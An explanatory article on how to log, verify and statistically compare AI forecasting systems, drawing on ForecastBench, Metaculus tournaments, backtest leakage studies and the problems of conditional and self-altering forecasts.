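If the strings match, the file existed by the date of publication. The random line stops outsiders from guessing the forecast. Without it, a competitor who knew the wording of the entry could hash it with every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which version matched.

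The proof has a gap. A dishonest owner could prepare eleven files, forecasting 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, publish all eleven hashes and later show only the file that did best. To prevent this, the owner can number the entries and include the hash of each entry in the next one. The latest hash then commits the owner to the whole log, because removing or editing any entry changes every later hash. The owner also has to announce in advance where the hashes will appear, so that they can't keep a second log in reserve.

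A hash doesn't show that the AI system named in the log made the forecast, or that the log's owner entered every forecast the system made. An outsider can check those things only by running the system or by comparing the log with the provider's billing records.

### How ForecastBench keeps its records

ForecastBench follows most of these rules in public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that a new round starts every two weeks. The organisers draw the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and publish them at 00:00 UTC on the due date. Entrants have until 23:59:59 that day to upload forecasts on 500 questions. The benchmark publishes the forecasts a day later and starts to resolve them after 14 days. Because entrants upload to the organisers' storage, they don't date their own forecasts. Bastani and colleagues add that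 the benchmark never fills in predictions for past rounds.

The organisers record each market question's price on the day they drew the question. These records showed that GPT-4.5, which had the price in its prompt, submitted exactly that number on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a median distance from the price of half a percentage point and a correlation with it of 0.994, so its good score on those questions mostly reflected the market's accuracy.

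The price in the log should also carry the same time stamp as the forecast, because a user who compares a system's forecast with last week's price gives the system credit for a week of news. On 3,175 questions, Dominus compared prices from the day forecasts were due with the ten-day-old prices that forecasters had seen. The newer prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older ones.

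The benchmark used to fill blanks on market questions with the crowd's forecast. By August 2026, according to Dominus, it filled them with 50%, and a system had to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. Someone who cannot beat the market therefore no longer gains by leaving market questions blank. The 95% rule also limits how much a system's breakdown halfway through a round can distort the comparison.

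New systems also wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, because the organisers found that a stable ranking needs about that much data. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a preliminary board, which a system can join after 225 of its questions from data series have resolved, typically after about ten days. A company can set a similar waiting period to avoid announcing a winner after a good first week.

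The public files let an outsider check the benchmark. Dominus downloaded 2,065 forecast files with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, recomputed the scores, and also had access to 239 past versions of the leaderboard. When the benchmark switched to the Brier Index in March 2026, the leaderboard's column names stayed the same. Anyone who plotted the scores over time without knowing about the switch would have seen every system's score jump sharply on one day. A log should therefore name the scoring rule next to each score.

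The files lack one of the fields in the pump entry. Dominus found that one anonymous leading entry had 67% of its forecasts within half a point of a market price. The system may have copied prices, or it may have reached similar conclusions on its own. Nobody outside can tell which, because external entrants don't have to publish the information their systems received.

Outcomes can also change after the resolver has entered them. For questions from data series, such as whether the weather station at Abbeville in France will be warmer on a later date, Karger and colleagues resolve to the latest published data, so a correction by the weather service can turn a Yes into a No. This keeps the benchmark accurate, and a private log can do the same if it records the old value, the new value and the dates on which someone read them.

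### A fortune without a log

A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. Scott Alexander believed him, and the claim may well be true, but the post cites no public log, and the account lacks the information a reader would need to judge how much skill was involved.

A reader would want to know how many bets the result rests on. Someone who starts with $35 and doubles it 16 times in a row has about $2.3 million, and at even odds one person in 65,536 would do this by luck. Luck is a very poor explanation if the money came from thousands of small bets on unrelated events, but a much better one if a few large bets produced most of it. The reader would also want to know how many other accounts the founder had tried, and how many people with similar systems lost their $35 and never mentioned it publicly.

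A user could answer some of this from Kalshi's account records. But those records would show profits rather than probabilities, so the user could not check whether events the system forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

Tournament results are less spectacular but harder to cherry-pick. A bot from Preseen, the company Alexander links to the Kalshi winnings, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two people. By July, its entry in the summer cup was around fortieth. Metaculus published both results, so the company could not hide the weaker one from customers.

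### Why a backtest is a weak substitute

A developer without a log can offer a backtest, but the system being tested may have information from after the date on which it is supposed to be forecasting. A log rules this out because the forecast was recorded before the outcome occurred.

Some backtest questions reveal their answers because they could have resolved in only one way by the time of the test, like the one about Queen Elizabeth. Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports can reveal their answers for a different reason, which is that newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set that Paleka and colleagues examined, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. One of its questions, which nobody would have asked beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in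 early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set was too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

Date-limited searches can also return information from after the cutoff. The team searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September. One result was a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. Websites update old pages without changing their dates. Official figures are also revised. Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases now hold only the corrected numbers, which no forecaster had at the time.

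Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that such leaks explain the good results of AI forecasters. Some leaks may help all systems equally and so not change their ranking. Later work has tried to measure the effect of leaks.

The usual check for whether a model remembers the answers compares its scores on questions that resolved before its training data ended with its scores on later ones, and treats better scores on the older questions as a sign of memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, so none could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd, and would have failed the check. They did better because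 they knew more about the world close to the end of their training.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because memory can hide a real weakness and produce level scores. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data alone can separate memory from legitimate knowledge, so an auditor needs outside evidence, such as a known cutoff date or a second model whose training ended before the questions resolved. A sudden drop in performance at the cutoff points to memory, because remembered answers stop there while general knowledge fades gradually. These methods found the leaks that Zhang and Stadie planted in test models, though they can miss small ones. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspect.

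Small leaks matter because even a little memory of the outcome improves the score a lot. Suppose an event happened and a model without leaked information would have said 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes 75% of the error. Moving 30% of the way removes 51%. These figures assume that memory always pulls the forecast towards what happened.

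*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looked for leaks in the written explanations that three models gave for their forecasts on 2,769 questions. The method splits each explanation into single claims, finds when each claim first became public, and estimates its weight in the forecast. On the 827 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, leaked claims carried at most 0.6% of the weight without search and 16.7% to 18.5% with date-limited search. The models could not have learned those facts in training, so the search engine must have supplied them.

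The paper also introduces a filter that removes claims from after the cutoff and makes the model forecast again from what remains. On the 1,942 older questions, it cut the leaked share by 83–89%, to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and worsened the Brier scores by 0.003 to 0.015. Part of the lost accuracy probably came from leaked information. The filter checks only the model's explanation, so it cannot detect a memory that the model uses without mentioning it.

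Limiting agents to a frozen copy of the web prevents leaks through search more thoroughly. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test built by FutureSearch with 1,907 resolved questions, in which agents can search only a stored snapshot of the internet. FutureSearch published an earlier version of the data with the criteria, the outcome, the agent's research and reasoning, and an explanation of the resolution in each row, so readers can check an entry without searching. But a snapshot doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and models with later training data will have learned more of the 1,907 answers.

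Backtest results have also failed to hold up. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model beat the human crowd, scoring 0.0934 against 0.0952. Without a statistical correction that the researchers had not applied to the crowd, the model scored 0.0999 and lost. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and the review suggests that the search tool may have let in later information.

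A backtest is still an easy way to weed out a bad prompt or a broken search tool before using a system for live forecasts. A company that runs one should store the results separately and begin its log with its first live forecast.

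## How many resolved forecasts are needed, and what public records show

If a company logs forecasts from two AI systems, one will almost always have a better average Brier score. How strong the evidence is that it is the better forecaster depends on how many questions have resolved and how far apart the two systems' forecasts were.

### Why a gap of ten percentage points takes 660 questions

Suppose every order a company places has a 70% chance of arriving on time. System A says 70% each time and System B says 60%. When an order arrives on time, A's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When an order is late, A's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). A's average advantage is therefore:

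0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation, which measures how much the result varies from one question to the next, is about 0.092, or nine times the advantage. Averaging over n independent questions shrinks this variation to 0.092/√n, the standard error. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that two equally good systems look different by luck only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% "power"), A's true advantage must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

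n = (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

The number is so large because the two systems would score equally if 65% of orders arrived on time. The company therefore has to show that the true frequency is above 65%, which is only five points below 70%. If it already knew that the true frequency was either exactly 60% or exactly 70%, about 140 questions would usually be enough.

If the true chance is p, one system reports p and the other is off by d, the company needs about 31 × p(1 − p)/d² resolved questions to tell which system is more accurate.

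| True chance, and System A's forecast | System B's forecast | A's average advantage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.25 | 26 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 280 |

A short log can therefore reveal a very bad system, but it can't rank two good ones. These numbers also depend on A being exactly right. If A forecast 75% instead of 70%, it would still be closer to the true probability than B, but the company would need about 2,640 questions to show it.

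Both systems should answer the same questions. If A and B forecast different orders, chance differences in which orders arrive late add noise to the comparison, and each system needs about 3,300 questions instead of 660. Questions on which both give the same probability don't help show which is better, so a company that only wants to compare the two need not resolve them.

### Simulated oracles

Real forecasters are off by different amounts on different questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by Nikos Bosse, simulates this with a king who must choose between two oracles, one that always reports the true probability and one that reports it with random noise.

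Each run of the simulation drew 1,000 true probabilities, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and an outcome for each. Bosse added the noise to the logarithm of the odds because a five-point change matters more near certainty. Moving from 50% to 55% barely changes the odds, but moving from 94.5% to 99.5% raises them from 17 to 1 to 199 to 1. At a noise level of 0.5, a typical error turns 70% into about 59% or 79%, and the noisy oracle is off by 6.5 points on average. Bosse then compared the oracles' logarithmic scores and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

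With 100 questions, the test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the oracle with a noise level of 0.5 beat the perfect oracle about 24% of the time, and one with twice the noise won 8% of the time.

In a reader's example, which anyone can check with a binomial calculator, each event has a 45% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 45% and the other always says 55%. The 55% forecaster is worse but gets the better score if more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

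Another reader asked whether anyone should care about a difference that 100 questions can't reveal. Bosse answered that a forecaster who is consistently ten points off is worse in a way that matters. How much it matters depends on the decision. A buyer who hires spare pumps whenever the chance of a late delivery is above 35% would hire them if the forecast chance of on-time delivery were 60%, but not if it were 70%. If the buyer's threshold were 10%, they would hire the pumps either way and could choose the cheaper system.

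### Questions that share a cause

All these figures assume independent questions. If ten orders pass through the same port, one strike can delay them all, so the ten outcomes provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. A common estimate of the equivalent number of independent questions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related questions and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. A log of 660 forecasts then provides as much evidence as about 236 independent ones, and the company would need about 1,850 forecasts to match 660 independent ones.

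Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the superforecasters' forecasts with market prices for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters did better, with an average Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101. These figures assume that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters would also have scored better if she had lost.

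In Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won all four races. Those races account for about four-fifths of the gap. If the Republicans had won them, the market would have come out ahead by about 0.024. The superforecasters' lead therefore rests mostly on one correct judgement, that the Democrats would do better than traders expected.

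Metaculus weights some questions in its bot tournaments to counteract links between them. When it recalculated its spring 2026 ranking without the weights, the top ten bots stayed the same, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places.

### Records that go out of date

A company that resolves one question a day needs about 22 months to resolve 660. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, so much of the log will come from a system the company no longer uses.

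A model's settings can affect its forecasting score. Metaculus runs its own bots, using the same prompt with many different models. In spring 2026, its bot using GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort averaged 11.3 Peer points per question, against 4.6 for the same model at its standard setting. Metaculus tested eight such pairs, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight. The pairs were not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. If they had been, this result would occur by luck once in 256 tries.

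Newer models are not necessarily better forecasters. GPT-5.2 at high effort averaged 8.6 points, less than GPT-5.1, though the gap is within the noise. The older o3, the clear winner among these models a year earlier, averaged 8.5.

Outside entrants could change their bots during the season, so some of the tournament's scores average several versions of a system. A company can avoid this by running the old and new versions side by side on every new question for a few months. It will learn quickly if the new version is much worse. If not, the old record is a reasonable first estimate for the new version, as long as the log marks the change.

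### Metaculus' bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared AI forecasters with professionals in six seasons since the third quarter of 2024. Human effort limits the size of these comparisons. According to Metaculus, the tournament's original design gave the bots more than 300 questions, to make their ranking more reliable, but gave the ten paid professionals only 100.

In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

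Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. With 173 bots, some will do well on any set of questions by luck, but a bot that got onto the team by luck was no more likely than the others to be lucky on the 99 questions that decided the comparison.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score, which is negative when the professionals did better.

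| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots seem to get worse over the first four scores, but, as Metaculus points out, the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been 15 points throughout. The professionals' lead in Q2 2025 is clear, since Metaculus put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.00001. The jump to −1.25 in spring 2026 is also much too large to be noise.

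The interval for spring 2026 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, down from about 42 in Q2 2025. The two teams' forecasts had probably become much more alike, with the bots badly wrong on fewer questions.

With 99 questions and a standard deviation of 18, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about five points or more. A forecaster who says 70% about events with a true chance of 70% beats one who says 60% by about 2.2 points on average. The spring 2026 data therefore don't rule out that the professionals were ahead by twice that much. To show that a lead of 1.25 points is real, Metaculus would need about 1,660 questions, or 17 seasons. Metaculus warns readers not to call the result a tie.

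Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784). The summer p-value of 0.935 is not directly comparable with the 0.247 that Metaculus reported for the spring, because the spring test was one-sided and could detect only a lead by the professionals. The two-sided test used in the summer would have given about 0.49 for the spring.

The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won, so counting wins would have been a poor way to compare them. On events with a true chance of 90%, a forecaster who says 99% will score better than one who says 90% nine times out of ten, but will have the worse average because the tenth forecast loses more than the other nine gain.

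As individuals, the professionals did better than the team scores suggest. In joint rankings, they took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six of the top ten, including the first four, in the summer. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because each additional competitor makes it more likely that someone is misplaced by chance. The bot manticAI, for example, came fourth among the bots on all 297 questions of the spring season but only ninth on the 99 that the professionals also answered. The top ten bots' averages ran from 13.2 to 18.9 points, each with an interval about 8.5 points wide, so the season's results don't show which of them was best.

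These results apply to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals. A user who picks an AI forecaster without seeing any record may get a weaker one.

Metaculus also split the spring results by question type. The bot team scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 27 numerical questions. These samples are small, and Metaculus advises against giving the differences much weight. Two features of the platform may have helped the bots on numerical questions. Its software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst ones. A program can also easily put narrow spikes of probability on whole numbers, which a person would have to draw by hand. Metaculus changes the format of a question when it notices this.

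### An AI system wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete directly. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system had won it for the first time. De Neufville reproduced a ranking from 20 August in which a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places.

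This was a real change from a year earlier, when de Neufville thought that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. But the cup is weak evidence about any one system. Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup but was only around fortieth in the summer cup by July. Even with just two forecasters in Bosse's simulation, the worse one sometimes won a contest of 50 questions, and the cup has far more competitors. A forecaster can also lose more than 40 points on one confident miss, which would erase a 40-point lead.

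De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The bots' repeated finishes near the top are better evidence about AI forecasters as a group than one victory is about the winner. The next Metaculus cup will end on 1 January 2027.

### The parity claim

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and on 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with them. Its case had three parts:

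- Overall, the institute could not statistically distinguish systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind from the superforecasters.
- On questions from prediction platforms ("market questions"), Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, as did one anonymous entry.
- On questions from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

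The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. AI systems have a natural advantage on questions about data series, where much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates.

The p-values for the overall comparison were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by luck 41% of the time. Forecasters who differ slightly in accuracy would often produce such a gap too. To establish parity, the institute would have to state beforehand how large a difference matters, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

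It acknowledged several of these limits. The intervals overlap substantially, so the results fit parity better than a lead for AI and may shift as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the statistical extrapolation linking them to today's systems becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's reply, eight days later, focused on that last point. The superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment argues that they don't normally work this way, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also doubts that market questions test judgement. The institute's own examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and anyone can answer both from a database.

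The criticism of the working conditions is strong, because the professionals at Metaculus can discuss their forecasts and the superforecasters on ForecastBench mostly did not. The effect of the old baseline is harder to judge. If superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI tools, the benchmark underrates them. But the benchmark scores everyone relative to market prices. If those have also become more accurate, AI systems now have a harder time beating them by the same margin, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI systems.

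Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, whose professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true of the results published by then, but less than six weeks later, on 2 September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring score of −1.25.

The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December, so the parity claim still depends on the 2024 forecasts. The Metaculus seasons partly support the claim because they compare current systems with current professionals on the same questions at the same time.

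### 527 entries and one market price

In August 2026 Dominus tested whether any ForecastBench entry forecast better than the market. The analysis covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, including the superforecasters' median. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the average difference from the market's Brier score for each sample. The middle 95% of these averages gave an interval for the entry's advantage.

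An entry exactly as good as the market still has a 2.5% chance of an interval that lies wholly on the winning side, so testing 527 entries can produce apparent winners by luck. According to Dominus, 437 of the entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. Two entries looked better than the market, about as many as luck alone would produce among those 90.

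Dominus corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises down the list. With 527 tests and a 5% cap on the share of false discoveries, the limit is 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, and so on. The procedure accepts every entry up to the last one that meets its limit.

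The best entry, a version of Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters had one of 0.017. Both are far above their limits, so the procedure found no entry that beat the market. It found 442 that did worse, slightly more than the 437 from the simple intervals, because the limit is looser when so many entries are clearly worse than the market.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis, so they were not chosen from 527 candidates for their good results. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard, but it is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the same leaderboard, based on many of the same resolved questions, so luck may have helped it get chosen.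 Testing Cassi on new questions would settle the matter.

The 442 were tested against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes them as doing worse than the price they were shown, but that price was ten days old and less accurate, so the actual test was a little harder. Some entries near the boundary would look better against the older price. The institute used the newer price because systems in the tournament have search tools and can look for the latest news.

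### The copier line

The easiest way to judge the market price as a forecast is to calculate the score a system would get by repeating it. Dominus calls this score the copier line.

ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the due-date price from each entry's score, so someone who submitted that price would get an adjusted score of exactly zero. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, so a zero became a Brier Index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3. But nobody received the due-date price. A system that copied the price in its instructions would do worse by 0.0076, which gives:

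(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.9

On the same day, the superforecasters' index was about 4.7 points above this line and Cassi's was about 5.7 points above. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below the line, so about three-quarters would have done at least as well by copying. Both lines move as the mix of questions changes, so an index from another month should be compared with a line calculated for that month.

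ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much a system depends on it. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With the price, it was 68.1, still below the copier line, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price itself.

The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Their margin over the baseline that copies the market price therefore measures what they added to that price, and the same is true of Cassi's margin. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little to add.

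A system can thus score well on market questions through good research, a good market price, or both, but only the research helps a user whose question has no market. The index of 51.5 understates what such a user can expect, because these simple models lack the search tools and other aids that leading systems use. A score of 76 overstates it, because the systems that reached it had the market price.

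### One system, one kind of question

A user deciding whether to rely on an AI system can start from the public records if the system did well in them and the question resembles the ones they used. A top system will probably forecast about as well as a skilled professional on a clearly worded question that resolves within a few months from sources on the open web. Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how quickly this success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

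Overall accuracy can hide weak areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. AI systems that rely on crowd prices may inherit this bias.

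When a question has a market price, the user should treat that price as the forecast to beat. In ForecastBench, only Cassi's system has even suggestive evidence of improving on market prices, so a forecast from another system that is far from the price needs a specific reason, such as news from the last hour. When a question has no market price, the user should compare the forecast with the base rate. The user's own log is important here because no public benchmark covers the user's suppliers.

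Suppose the log contains 40 resolved delivery forecasts. The system's average Brier score is 0.17, against 0.19 for the base rate, and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√40, or about 0.024, so the 95% interval for the system's advantage runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. Because the interval includes zero, the user can't conclude that the system beats the base rate. But the system is unlikely to be worse by more than 0.03, which may be enough if the forecasts are cheap and the explanations are useful.

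Checking whether events the system forecasts at 70% happen 70% of the time takes similar effort. Even if they do, the observed frequency over 20 such events will usually fall between 50% and 90%. To narrow that range to 65–75%, the user needs about 320 forecasts at that probability. A log of a few dozen forecasts can still reveal gross overconfidence, for example if half of the events forecast at 95% fail to happen.

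Users who can't tell which of two systems forecasts better can average their forecasts. This takes little effort and avoids the risk of relying on the worse system alone.

A user who searches a log topic by topic may find a group of questions on which the system looks excellent only by chance. If the system is no better than the base rate on any of ten unrelated topics, there is still about a 22% chance that it will look significantly better on at least one. The user should therefore name the one or two kinds of question that matter before looking at the scores, and test any surprising result in another group on the next batch.

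## Forecasts that resolve too late or never

A log of supplier deliveries fills up within months. Some of the forecasts that people most want from an AI system cannot be scored in time, or at all:

- A long-range forecast is about an event so distant that nobody can score it while the result is still useful. An example is the number of people whom pandemics will kill over the next century.
- A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance that an order arrives late if dock workers strike. If they don't strike, the question is void and nobody scores the forecast.
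- A causal forecast estimates how much a decision would change an outcome, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. Events can show the number of deaths with the mandate or without it, but never both.
- A self-altering forecast changes the event it describes, because someone acts on it. A hospital that expects to run out of a drug will order more.

### When the condition fails

If the condition in a conditional question isn't met, a prediction market refunds its traders, and a company can mark the question as void in its log. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score, because they cover only the cases that get scored. But if the condition is a strike with a 5% chance, only about one question in twenty resolves. When the true chance is 70%, it takes about 660 resolved questions to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%, so it would take about 13,200 conditional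 ones.

Conditional forecasts can still be more useful than unconditional ones. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes an unconditional forecast as a blend of the forecasts for each scenario. Suppose a dock strike has a 10% chance, and an order has a 30% chance of arriving on time with a strike and 80% without. The unconditional forecast is 75%, which gives a buyer little help in deciding what to do once the dockers vote to strike.

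The condition in a conditional forecast also needs resolution criteria. One of the company's examples asks when the United States will lift a restriction on an AI model, if the reason for it was a genuine risk of foreign access and not a policy mistake. Anyone can look up the date, but the officials' reasons may stay secret, so the forecast could remain unscored even after the restriction ends.

The problem is worse for rare outcomes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If models had those abilities for a hundred years and no such epidemic happened,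 that would still favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only about 3.4 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in late 2025 and found that they did worse on conditional questions. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump to full ability once a model grasps the idea. They would not guess whether current systems beat an average smart person on these questions, but they thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expects a new benchmark to provide a better measure in a few months.

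There is little newer evidence. Potash's test suggests that some 2026 models combine conditional probabilities consistently, at least on short written records. In September 2026 the institute began publishing conditional forecasts by leading models on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, but those forecasts have not resolved yet.

### An election and an economy

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it as a causal one. In Alexander's example, a person in 2025 wants to know whether voting for the Democrats hurts the economy, so they ask how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. But the Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, for instance after a Republican president has raised prices with tariffs and a war. The bad economy could then last into 2027 whoever won.

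Suppose the election has no effect on the economy at all, and the chances are as follows:

| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases the economy was already bad. The chance of a bad 2027 if they win is therefore 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 20%, or about 53%. If the Republicans win, the economy was already bad in a quarter of cases, and the chance is about 33%. Both forecasts are correct and would score well. But the election has no effect on the economy in this example, so a voter who took the 21-point gap as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong by the whole gap.

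The gap between the conditional forecasts can even have the opposite sign from the effect of a win. If a Democratic win lowered the chance of a bad 2027 by five points in both rows, the forecast would be about 48% given a Democratic win and still 33% given a Republican win.

Careful wording removes some of the confusion between a policy's effects and the conditions that lead to it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses a federal mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The researchers therefore told forecasters to assume that the government introduced the policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Forecasters then had no reason to consider what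 kind of crisis would lead to a mandate. If the mandate started in a year instead, they would have to guess the state of the pandemic by then.

Another remedy is to split the question into more branches. In the table, comparing the parties separately for a bad and a good 2026 economy correctly gives a difference of zero in both rows. Alexander points out that an AI system could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 branches, too many for a person to forecast by hand. At least one company already tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

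The method corrects only for variables that someone thought to include. It also misestimates the effect of the decision if one of those variables is a result of the decision. If the new Congress would help the economy by passing a tax law, a comparison that holds the tax law fixed leaves out part of the effect. Only one of the 1,024 branches can happen, so at most one of those forecasts will ever be scored.

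### A warning that scores as an error

Suppose an AI system forecasts an 80% chance that a hospital will run out of intravenous fluid this month. The hospital orders more, and the fluid lasts. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, while a 20% forecast would have scored 0.04.

Asking more questions doesn't correct this. Suppose the system gives 20 such warnings. Without them, 16 shortages would have followed, but the hospital's orders prevent 12. The table compares this system with one that always forecasts 20%.

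| System | Who relies on it | Shortages in 20 months | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% | The hospital, which orders more each time | 4 | 0.52 |
| Says 20% | Nobody, and the hospital still follows the other system | 4 | 0.16 |
| Says 20% | The hospital, which does nothing | 16 | 0.52 |

A manager who compared the first two rows would switch to the complacent system and then have four times as many shortages.

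Sometimes no single number is correct. Suppose the hospital orders more whenever the forecast is above 50%, and that an order cuts the chance of a shortage from 80% to 20%. A forecast of 80% makes the true chance 20%, and a forecast of 20% leaves it at 80%. If the hospital instead scaled its order to the forecast, so that a forecast of f made the true chance 0.8 − 0.6f, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but less useful than knowing that the chance is 80% with no extra order and 20% with a full one.

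The hospital should therefore ask for two conditional forecasts for the month before deciding, one if it places no extra order and one if it does. If the system forecasts an 80% chance of a shortage without the order and 20% with it, and the hospital places the order, the hospital scores the 20% forecast and marks the 80% forecast as void. The warning then doesn't count as an error, but it isn't confirmed either. Because the hospital always orders more when the no-order forecast is high, it can test only low no-order forecasts. It could get some evidence about high ones by ignoring a few warnings at random, which might be acceptable for printer paper but not for intravenous fluid.

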